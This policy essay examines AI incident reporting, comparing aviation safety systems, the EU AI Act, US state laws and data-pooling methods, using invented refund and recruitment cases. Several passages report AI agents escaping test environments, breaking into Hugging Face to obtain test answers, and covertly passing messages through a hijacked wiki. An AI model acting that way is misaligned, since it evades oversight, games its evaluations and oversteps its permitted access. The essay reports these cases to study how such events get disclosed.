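In July 2025 the White House called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) devoted to AI, which Cybersecurity Dive says would share information about AI security threats. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* had argued for using the existing centers instead. By mid-November 2026 there was no sign of a launch.

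The government opened a different clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that engineers from industry and government use it to check and fix software vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it mainly handles weaknesses that AI models discover. Gold Eagle therefore helps fix flaws that AI finds in other software, and addresses failures of AI systems only incidentally.

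At its meeting on 12 November, a White House task force on AI discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways to let infrastructure companies disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It did not adopt any rules. CNA also notes that AI companies had disclosed their agents' escapes from test environments "often weeks or months after they occurred", and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which normally coordinates this kind of sharing, was absent from the project in October.

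The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency, legally protects most of this sharing. The Act lets companies share signs of cyber threats, and defences against them, with one another and with the government. It protects them from liability for doing so and, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, also deals with antitrust law, privilege and confidentiality.

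The Act was due to expire in September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, and Congress has revived or extended it only for short periods. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House's defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in early November that the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has also replaced a council where executives could discuss incidents under liability protections, and that the new council lacks those protections.

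Even a permanent Act would do little for Anna's case. The retailer could probably use it to share the words a fraudster used to trick the agent, after removing unrelated personal details. But when an agent picks the wrong order by itself, that is a malfunction, not a cyber threat. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where they have experience and face less political opposition, and collect other kinds later. He is probably right about the politics, but starting there would delay reporting of the failures that deployers see most often.

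### How 100 failures can lead to no reports

A failure has to survive several stages before it becomes a report:

expected reports = runs × failure rate × share recorded × share noticed × share reported

Each share applies to the failures left after the previous stage. Suppose the refund agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs, which makes 100 failures in 1,000,000 runs. If the retailer has a usable record of 10% of them, that leaves 10. If someone notices 30% of those, that leaves 3, and if the retailer reports 5% of those, the expected number of reports is 0.15. There is about an 86% chance that outsiders hear of none of the 100 failures.

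These values are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the whole chain for a real deployer. The formula also simplifies, because a customer like Anna can notice a failure that the retailer never recorded. But it shows why a count of reports can't be used as a failure rate. Suppose a second retailer has a better agent that fails only 20 times in a million runs. This retailer records every run, notices half of the failures and reports a fifth of those. It would file two reports, about 13 times as many as the retailer with the worse agent.

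In aviation, NASA's reporting system makes people more willing to report what they noticed, while airlines' flight-data programmes record nearly everything and use software for much of the detection.

### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

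The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. The FAA funds the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA holds the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes the choice between a regulator and another kind of agency among those that designers of AI reporting would face.

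Anyone involved in a flight, including mechanics, cabin crew and air traffic controllers, can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The reporter describes what happened and puts her name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may call her if something is unclear. NASA then sends the strip back with a date stamp and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details, such as the airline's name, before it publishes a report in a searchable database. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

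The stamped strip also gives the pilot a reason to report. If the FAA later finds that she broke a rule, she can use the strip to prove that she reported the event within ten days. The FAA will then normally waive the fine or suspension, although it can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. A separate regulation stops the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

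Most of the events reported to ASRS would be called near misses in AI. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that aviation reserves the word "accident" for events involving substantial damage or loss of life, and uses "incident" for events that substantially raise the risk of an accident. ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. When analysts see a hazard, they alert the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, and the fix can be as small as a corrected chart or a clearer taxiway sign.

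It is hard to know how many crashes these repairs prevented. NASA cautions that its reports can't establish how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report. The reports can prove that a problem exists, and that knowledge might have prevented the crash of Flight 514.

### Flight data from nearly every airline

ASRS relies on people to notice and report events, whereas Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) finds them in flight data. An airline in this programme copies data from recorders on its aircraft after ordinary flights, including speed, altitude, engine power and the position of the controls. Software then searches for departures from normal flying, such as an aircraft that is still too fast shortly before landing, which the crew may not have considered unusual.

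Pilots accepted this monitoring only with safeguards. The airline holds the data, but typically only a gatekeeper, often a pilot from the union, can connect an event with a crew. The gatekeeper can ask a crew why they approached a runway so fast, for example, without identifying them to their manager. After a limited period, the airline removes the information that identifies the crew. The FAA receives aggregate results, and its rules bar it from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

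A single airline can miss a hazard that its own fleet rarely encounters. Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined FOQA data with employees' reports, air traffic records and other sources. It covers nearly all US airline flights. MITRE operates it for the FAA, under agreements that prohibit using the data for punishment or for ranking airlines. A board of government and industry representatives decides what to study. An airline can compare itself with the average of the others but can't see a named competitor's results.

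One of the better-known studies combined airlines' data on cockpit warnings about nearby terrain. The warnings clustered around the San Francisco Bay Area, where aircraft were following approved routes over hills, and the FAA changed procedures there. To any single airline, the warnings might have looked like occasional pilot errors or false alarms. An observability vendor could make the same kind of finding about a shared refund agent.

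The main evidence for the value of flight data is the particular hazards that analysts used it to find and remove. People also credit data sharing with the 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008, a figure from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. ASIAS began only in 2007, so it can't explain most of that fall. Better terrain warning equipment, training and aircraft all contributed, and nobody ran a controlled trial of FOQA.

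Having safety data doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board then searched records that had already been collected between October 2021 and December 2024, and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

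### How far the comparison holds

McGregor argues that AI needs aviation's blameless culture, in which people report failures because they know the reports are meant to prevent future ones. Pilots and airlines also have self-interested reasons to report hazards. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die from it, and one airline's crash can scare passengers away from every airline. The engineer who repairs the refund agent's search tool faces neither risk, and a competitor's bad refunds may even bring the retailer some customers.

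The FAA can also offer to waive a pilot's suspension in return for a report, because it has the power to suspend her. The retailer's engineer has no licence to lose. She is more likely to fear that her employer will fire her or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and no agency can protect her from that without a new law. A promise of leniency also gives the retailer little reason to report if it faced no punishment anyway. Voluntary reporting in aviation therefore works partly because of the mandatory rules around it.

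The other large difference is that flight data is more standardized than AI logs. A few dozen airlines carry almost all US passengers, and US rules specify around 90 measurements that a modern airliner's crash recorder must store. An approach that is 30 knots too fast means much the same at every airline. AI deployers include banks, schools, kitchenware shops and people with an agent on a laptop, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording AI activity are still unfinished. Even if every company recorded the same fields, software couldn't detect a wrong refund as easily as excessive speed.

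Models also change much faster than aircraft. A Boeing 737 may fly for 25 years, but a developer can replace a model within months, and a report about the old model's mistakes may then be out of date. Other reports would still be useful, because some hazards come from the software around the model. The surname search in the refund agent would remain a hazard with almost any model, and so would a missing check in the payment code.

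A programme could start with shops that use the same refund agent, where AI most resembles aviation. They are a bit like airlines flying the same aircraft, because they have the same tools and instructions and probably similar traces. They could agree on a few measurable events, such as a refund that staff later reversed, and let an outside body compare the results. Hospitals or banks that use the same product might be better candidates, since they already have regulators and some experience of sharing reports. MITRE could be a good host because it runs both ASIAS and the AI incident scheme, and it cites its aviation work in presenting the latter.

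ASRS may be easier to copy than FOQA, because a written account doesn't require traces in a standard format. The retailer's engineer could describe the two customers called Reid without naming them, and an analyst could telephone her to ask which version of the model was involved. Congress would have to give her some protection from her employer, and the body that received her report would need to be separate from any regulator that might fine the company.

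### Flaw reports, contracts and insurance

Most of the difficulty with incident reports comes from the harm they describe. A flaw report can avoid this difficulty by describing a weakness and how to reproduce it, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The retailer could report that "the agent picks the first of two matching orders without checking the name" and leave out Anna, Alan and the £40.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI systems, modelled on the way security researchers disclose software vulnerabilities. People would submit reports on a standard form. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaws, not just security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith. A coordination centre would send each report to every company the flaw might affect, since a prompt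 that defeats one developer's safeguards often defeats another's.

This last part would be especially useful for the refund agent, where the software company, the model's developer and other shops all have a reason to know. However, the proposal is mainly for outside researchers, who can test a public chatbot but can't access a retailer's order system. A deployer could file the same form about its own agent, though a promise from the developer wouldn't protect it from lawsuits by its customers. Flaw reports also don't show how often a flaw causes trouble, and someone has to read them all. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their rewards for reported bugs because they were receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written by AI.

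Congress is considering a modest version of the idea. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises a bill that directs NIST, the US standards agency, to establish a voluntary programme for collecting flaws, with support for a national database. The committee's draft substitute of June 2026 is more cautious about incidents. Under it, NIST "shall seek to convene stakeholders to consider the development of a process" for collecting them (House Science Committee, 2026), so the agency could comply by holding meetings without creating a process. In the Senate, Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July to improve the tracking of security and safety incidents. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a reporting hub that would use the OECD's definitions and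 therefore cover hazards as well as incidents.

Companies can put reporting requirements in their contracts without waiting for Congress. The retailer could require the software company to tell it about any serious fault that another customer finds, and promise to report any it finds itself. The contract could also require both to keep the trace of a disputed refund for 90 days and allow them to share a version without names. The software company could negotiate similar terms with the model's developer. A small shop would probably have to accept whatever contract it was offered, but a large chain or a government could insist on these terms.

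Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a proposal under which the Defense Department's staff and contractors could report certain AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A buyer that large could get consistent reports from many suppliers. But suppliers under contract normally report only to the buyer, and the military has more reason than most buyers to keep that information secret.

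Insurers could learn about AI failures at many companies, because each claim describes a loss. They also need failure rates to set prices. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, which requires measuring how well the tool performed at the start. An insurer could offer the retailer a lower premium for keeping full traces and reporting near misses.

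Since January 2026, standard policy wording that many US insurers use has included optional exclusions for generative AI, and an insurer that excludes AI losses has little reason to study them. Anna's £40 is far too small to claim for, so it wouldn't appear in claims data anyway, and insurers may treat that data as a commercial advantage.

Experience with cyber insurance is not very encouraging either. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on interviews with people who respond to data breaches, found that the lawyers in charge discouraged investigators from writing down their findings, for fear that a court would later demand the report. Insurers often helped select these lawyers and paid for many of the investigations, but learned little about what caused the breaches.

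## What the law requires deployers to record and report

The retailer doesn't have to tell any regulator that its agent refunded Alan Reid instead of Anna. The EU's AI Act reserves most of its duties on logs and incidents for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes these as AI used in sensitive areas, such as policing, education, credit scoring and employment, or as a safety component in a regulated product. A refund agent fits neither description, but software that sorts job applications fits the first.

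Suppose the retailer opens a warehouse in Rotterdam and starts screening applicants with new software in January 2028. A software company built the program on a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude. The program scores each CV out of 100, and the retailer interviews the people with the highest scores. On 3 April an HR manager notices that almost nobody who mentioned parental leave got an interview. She submits an invented CV twice, once with a year of parental leave and once without, and the leave lowers the score from 78 to 52.

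### What the recruitment software has to record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log should help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the software company and the deployer monitor it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. But the Act specifies what the log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For recruitment software, a log with a date, an applicant number and a score might be enough, even though it would not show whether parental leave had affected the score.

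The manager found that out with her own test, but she would still need the stored CVs and scores to work out which past applicants should have had an interview.

The software company (under Article 19) and the retailer (under Article 26) must each keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* limits the retailer's duty to logs the retailer controls. If the program runs on the software company's servers, the retailer may have none. These articles don't require the model's developer to keep logs, so it can delete its copies after 30 days, or keep nothing under zero data retention (ZDR).

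Six months is longer than the default retention period of many observability vendors. Under LangSmith's 14-day default, the trace for an applicant rejected on 10 January would be deleted by 24 January, whereas the Act would require the log to be kept until at least July. But if the manager hadn't noticed the pattern until September, the winter's records could already have been lawfully deleted. Some companies may also struggle to meet the six-month minimum. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

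### From the retailer to the authorities

Under the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of several outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes in full. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Outcome | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
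| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Most people who take a long parental leave are women, so the low scores are probably indirect sex discrimination, which EU law forbids in hiring. That would make this a serious incident under the fundamental-rights outcome.

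The retailer has to tell the software company immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The software company must send the authority its own report within 15 days of learning of the problem, and it can submit an incomplete report first. If the software has discriminated against applicants in several EU countries, the limit could be two days.

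The software company must also investigate, and it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This rule is useful, but the underlying model can still change. If the model's developer retires the old version on 10 April, the authority may be unable to repeat the manager's test, and the developer may not know that anyone needed it.

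The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately, and if the notification concerns an infringement of fundamental rights, it also informs the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission. Article 20 requires the software company to inform its other customers if it corrects or withdraws a system that breaks the Act, so another employer with the same software should get a warning. No law guarantees a warning to the other shops with the faulty refund agent.

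### Which failures stay below the threshold

The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents on 26 September 2025, nearly two months after the deadline in the Act. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* covers the draft's examples of malfunctions, including misclassification, a drop in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the outcomes in the table. The draft also seems to reserve the fundamental-rights outcome for serious interference on a large scale, which would probably include the rejection of hundreds of parents but might not include the rejection of one.

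Much of what goes wrong in recruitment would therefore never be reported to an authority as an incident. The software might misread a forklift licence and reject the best driver, or lose 30 applications when a server fails. Both are bad for the applicants and the retailer, but neither is obviously a serious incident.

Deployers do have to report some near misses, under a separate duty. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system, used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it has to stop using the system and inform both the provider and the authority. If the manager had run her test before the retailer rejected anyone, the result could have triggered this duty even though no incident had occurred.

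The software company could learn about smaller failures through Article 72, which requires it to gather and analyse data on the system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, including data from deployers. An employer could report a misread licence this way, but the information would normally stay with the software company.

No final guidance seems to have appeared. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the text as a draft in August 2026. The European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes the guidance among the Commission's plans for the year.

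### The new dates

The retailer's case is set in 2028 because most high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay applies only to Chapter III of the Act.

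This makes it unclear when incident reporting starts, because Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in Chapter III but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* accordingly says that monitoring and reporting duties began on 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. Latvijas Banka gives the later dates for reporting. The later dates make more sense, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are also in the postponed part of Chapter III. Without those rules, it's hard to tell which systems' incidents anyone would have to report.

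Older systems may be exempt from these duties for much longer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the software company had launched its recruitment program in 2026 and left its design unchanged, the retailer might have no duty to keep logs or report the low scores. Replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change, but the software company would have an incentive to argue that it didn't.

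### Why the model's developer may never hear

These duties do not require the retailer or the software company to tell the model's developer about the low scores. In the other direction, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, and it requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide.

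If the fault is in the software company's instructions, this hardly matters. But if the model itself treats parental leave as a sign of a weaker candidate, other recruitment programs built on it may have the same bias.

Article 55 covers developers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. They have to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. Most large developers have also signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which adds deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these as 2 days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious incidents, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

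Under the Code, developers should also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents to them. The software company can then report an incident to the developer, but it doesn't have to. If the developer never hears about the parental leave case, it has nothing to report, and the AI Office would have to learn of the case from the Dutch authority.

Developers don't reliably notice problems themselves. In 2026 outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught this, and that the Code sets no clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour that does no measurable harm.

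The wiki case also shows how little of a report becomes public. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but refused to say when, although the law requires reports without undue delay. The AI Act has a public database of high-risk systems but no public register of incidents, and Article 78 requires authorities to protect confidential information. An outside researcher could look up the recruitment program in the database but would not find out there how it treated parents.

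EU law requires more openness with users of connected products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of these products have had to report severe security incidents within 24 hours, and also tell the affected users, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains. A biased score isn't a security incident, so this rule wouldn't help the applicants.

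### State laws in the US

In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* listed only China and the EU as requiring incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have since passed their own reporting laws. All three apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, and none requires reports from a business that only uses one. California's law gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours.

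*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Biased scores in a recruitment program fit none of these categories.

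In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to obtain the test's answers. Arnold and Llerena think that, under the definition, the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to disclose this, because nobody was injured and the link to a catastrophe is remote. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under EU law but that similar breaches in future may not be. One reason to share their doubt is that Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was unreleased.

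Even when an event qualifies for reporting, the state laws require little more than its date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They also find it odd that some of these laws limit how far states can share what developers tell them about internal use of models.

US employment rules are more relevant to the retailer. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, eight times the EU minimum. This duty applies to the deployer whether or not anything went wrong.

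As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required deployers to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had caused discrimination. High-risk uses included employment. Legislators then postponed the law to June 2026 and kept revising it, so this duty may not survive in its original form.

New York City requires employers to publish annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others were breaking it. H.R. 9333, a flaw-reporting bill in Congress, would not require deployers to report anything.

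### What hospitals have to report

US medical-device law requires organisations that use devices, such as hospitals, to report some harms. A hospital must report a death that a device may have contributed to, within ten working days, to the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. Hospitals can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The manufacturer must report a malfunction to the FDA, normally within 30 days, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

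Under the hospital rule, information therefore goes to the company that can repair the product. The comparison with AI isn't perfect, because the manufacturer of a scanner is more like the software company. The model's developer is more like the maker of a chip inside the scanner, and a hospital doesn't have to report to the chip maker.

Two other features of the system are worth copying. The FDA publishes most reports in a searchable database, without patients' names. Congress barred parties to private civil cases from using a hospital's report as evidence, unless the hospital knew the report contained false information. A similar rule for AI would remove much of deployers' fear that a report could be used as an admission.

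Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, after years of poor reporting. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, found that hospitals' device problems were reported to the FDA less than 1% of the time, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Underreporting continued after the law changed. The FDA inspected 17 hospitals after a series of injuries and deaths involving devices, and announced in 2016 that some had failed to file required reports. It believed these hospitals were not unusual.

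AI worsens the reporting system's weaknesses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports about roughly 950 devices with AI functions and concluded that the database was inadequate for judging their safety. A doctor can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but if software overlooks a small tumour, she may blame her own judgement or never find out.

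### Records that brokers have to keep

Financial regulators require firms to keep records even when no incident has occurred. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stockbrokers must keep communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and hand them over if the SEC asks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokers, confirmed in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology.

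If a broker's AI agent answers a client's question about a bond, the broker should keep the answer. It's less clear whether the recordkeeping rule also covers the agent's database searches and discarded drafts, so an examiner who finds bad advice might not be able to see what caused it.

The SEC has also enforced the rule when employees used unapproved tools. Since December 2021 it has fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep messages sent through personal phones and apps. If Tom worked for a broker and used his own ChatGPT account to write to clients, his employer could face the same kind of penalty. These fines give firms a strong reason to provide approved tools.

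Under the AI Act, EU banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs of high-risk AI systems as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

### Choosing between the duties

Lawmakers could require deployers to keep logs, report incidents, notify the model's developer or open their logs to an investigator. The invented figures for the refund agent give a rough idea of how these duties would interact. The retailer recorded 10% of 100 failures, noticed 30% of those and reported 5% of what it noticed. Suppose a duty to keep logs raises the share recorded to 90%, a duty to report raises the share reported to 80% for the failures it covers, and 2 of the 100 failures are serious.

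| Duty | Expected reports from 100 failures |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Report serious incidents | 0.2 |
| Keep logs | 1.35 |
| Keep logs and report serious incidents | 1.8 |
| Keep logs and report all failures | 21.6 |

A duty to report only serious incidents makes little difference here because it leaves out 98 of the 100 failures. The table probably understates the duty's value, since people are more likely to notice a serious failure than a trivial one, and a single report of discrimination is more useful than many reports of clumsy emails. But a high threshold still leaves an authority with very little evidence about ordinary failures.

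A duty to keep logs makes the other duties more useful and needs no agreement on what counts as an incident. It also removes some of the reward for keeping no records. The duty should specify what logs must contain more clearly than Article 12 does. For the recruitment program, the log would need the CV, the score, the software company's instructions and the exact version of the model. Full records are expensive and sensitive, so requiring them from every shop with a chatbot would be unreasonable. The duty could cover only agents that make decisions about people or can spend more than a set amount.

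**Reporting incidents.** Arnold and Llerena want reports to cover events that would change what the government or public believes about a risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure, even if they cause no harm. They would accept periodic, aggregated or anonymous reports to limit the burden of reporting. That approach would suit deployers, since the retailer could report discrimination within days and send a quarterly count of smaller failures, such as wrong refunds. No agency could read a separate account of each small failure. The AI Office unit with powers over model developers, for example, had 36 people in August 2026, according to TNW.

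Neither the duty to record nor the duty to report requires a company to look for failures. The retailer has to report a serious incident once it has identified one, so a company that never compares its rejected applicants has nothing to report. Requiring companies to test for foreseeable problems would help more than shortening the deadline. The manager compared two CVs in minutes, and the retailer could repeat that check every month.

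**Notifying the developer.** The lack of a duty to notify the model's developer is probably the easiest gap to close. The duty should fall on the software company, because the retailer may not know which model is inside the program. The software company could blame the model for problems caused by the company's own poor instructions, and a developer with thousands of business customers might receive a lot of unfounded complaints. The law could discourage this by requiring each report to include an example that the developer can reproduce. The manager's two CVs and the program's instructions would be enough, so no real applicant's details would have to leave the retailer.

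EU authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's logs from its provider, and the SEC can demand a broker's records. The duty to open logs to authorities is intrusive, but it is the only one of the four duties that lets someone outside the companies check whether a report is true. In the discrimination case, an investigator could remove any mention of parental leave from a sample of rejected CVs, score them again, and estimate how many people had missed an interview because their CV mentioned it.

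University researchers have no right to request deployers' logs. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Extending that right to cover every deployer would be excessive, but it could work for companies that run an agent on a very large scale, or after an authority has confirmed a serious incident.

If lawmakers adopted only two of these duties, they should probably choose keeping logs and notifying the developer. Neither would need a large new agency, and both would help get a fault repaired even if nobody classified it as an incident. Investigators will still need powers for the worst cases, but those powers will be of little use if the company has deleted the CVs and the developer has retired the model before investigators ask for them.

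## Pooling evidence from many companies without handing over raw logs

A company can keep perfect logs and still learn almost nothing about a rare failure, because its agent may not run often enough for the failure to occur. Suppose a retailer's refund agent pays the wrong customer once in every 100,000 runs, and the retailer has 20,000 runs a month. It should expect one wrong refund every five months. If 100 retailers of that size use the same agent, they should expect 20 a month in total.

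### What 100 shops can learn

When each run has a tiny chance of failing, the number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, λ:

λ = 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

chance of no failures = e^−λ = e^−0.2 ≈ 82%

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.82 ≈ 18%

For all 100 shops together, λ is 20, and the chance of no failures is about one in 500 million. In a typical month, about 18 of the shops would have a wrong refund. Of those, 16 would have exactly one, and each could reasonably dismiss it as a fluke.

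Pooling also gives a much more precise estimate of the failure rate. A shop with no wrong refunds in 20,000 runs can say only that the rate is probably below 15 in 100,000. Shops that found 20 wrong refunds in 2,000,000 pooled runs could say the rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.5 in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the shops count the same failure, that their systems are similar enough to share a failure rate, and that runs fail independently. The last assumption may not hold for real failures. If a model update caused the agent to mishandle names for one weekend, the shops might have 200 wrong refunds that month and none for the rest of the year. The calculation also includes failures that nobody finds. If the shops recorded 10% of failures and noticed 30% of those, as in the earlier example, they would find 0.6 cases instead of 20.

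Contracts and privacy law often rule out the simplest way to pool the evidence, which would be to send every trace to one place. Four other methods release less data.

| Method | What leaves the company | Whom the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before export | The text of each run, minus the personal details that the software found | The redaction software, and everyone who receives the text |
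| Summaries and clusters (Clio) | Full text, to whoever operates the system; readers get descriptions of large groups | The operator, and the language models that leave out private details |
| Clusters with differential privacy (Urania) | The same, but with random noise in what readers get | The operator |
| Queries sent to each company (Sentinel) | Totals | The authors of the query, and the body that combines the totals |

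### Redaction before export

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free model that finds personal details in text. It labels names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords, and other software can then replace each labelled passage. OpenAI designed the model to run on the user's own machine, so the retailer could clean its traces before sending them anywhere.

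On OpenAI's main benchmark, Privacy Filter found 98% of the private details (its recall), and 94% of what it marked was private (its precision). OpenAI also reports slightly higher scores after correcting the benchmark's labels. For these corrections, according to the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), reviewers looked at passages that the model had marked and the dataset had not, which would not reveal a name that both had missed.

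Other researchers got much worse results from Privacy Filter on other kinds of text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), which evaluated the tool on 32 datasets, gives an F1 score (a combination of recall and precision) of 0.60 on customer support text, compared with the 0.96 that OpenAI reported. In *RedactionBench* (2026), the tool's mean score was 0.62 on code and 0.23 on logs. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a rival tool, found that Privacy Filter caught about two-thirds of the personal details in legal and medical text, and that only about a quarter of what it marked was personal.

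Even a filter with 98% recall is more likely to miss something in a whole trace than to miss a single name. If Anna's trace contains six personal details and the filter misses each one independently 2% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 11%. With 65% recall, the chance is 92%. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested Privacy Filter on narratives from criminal cases and found that it missed at least one name in 66.6% of them.

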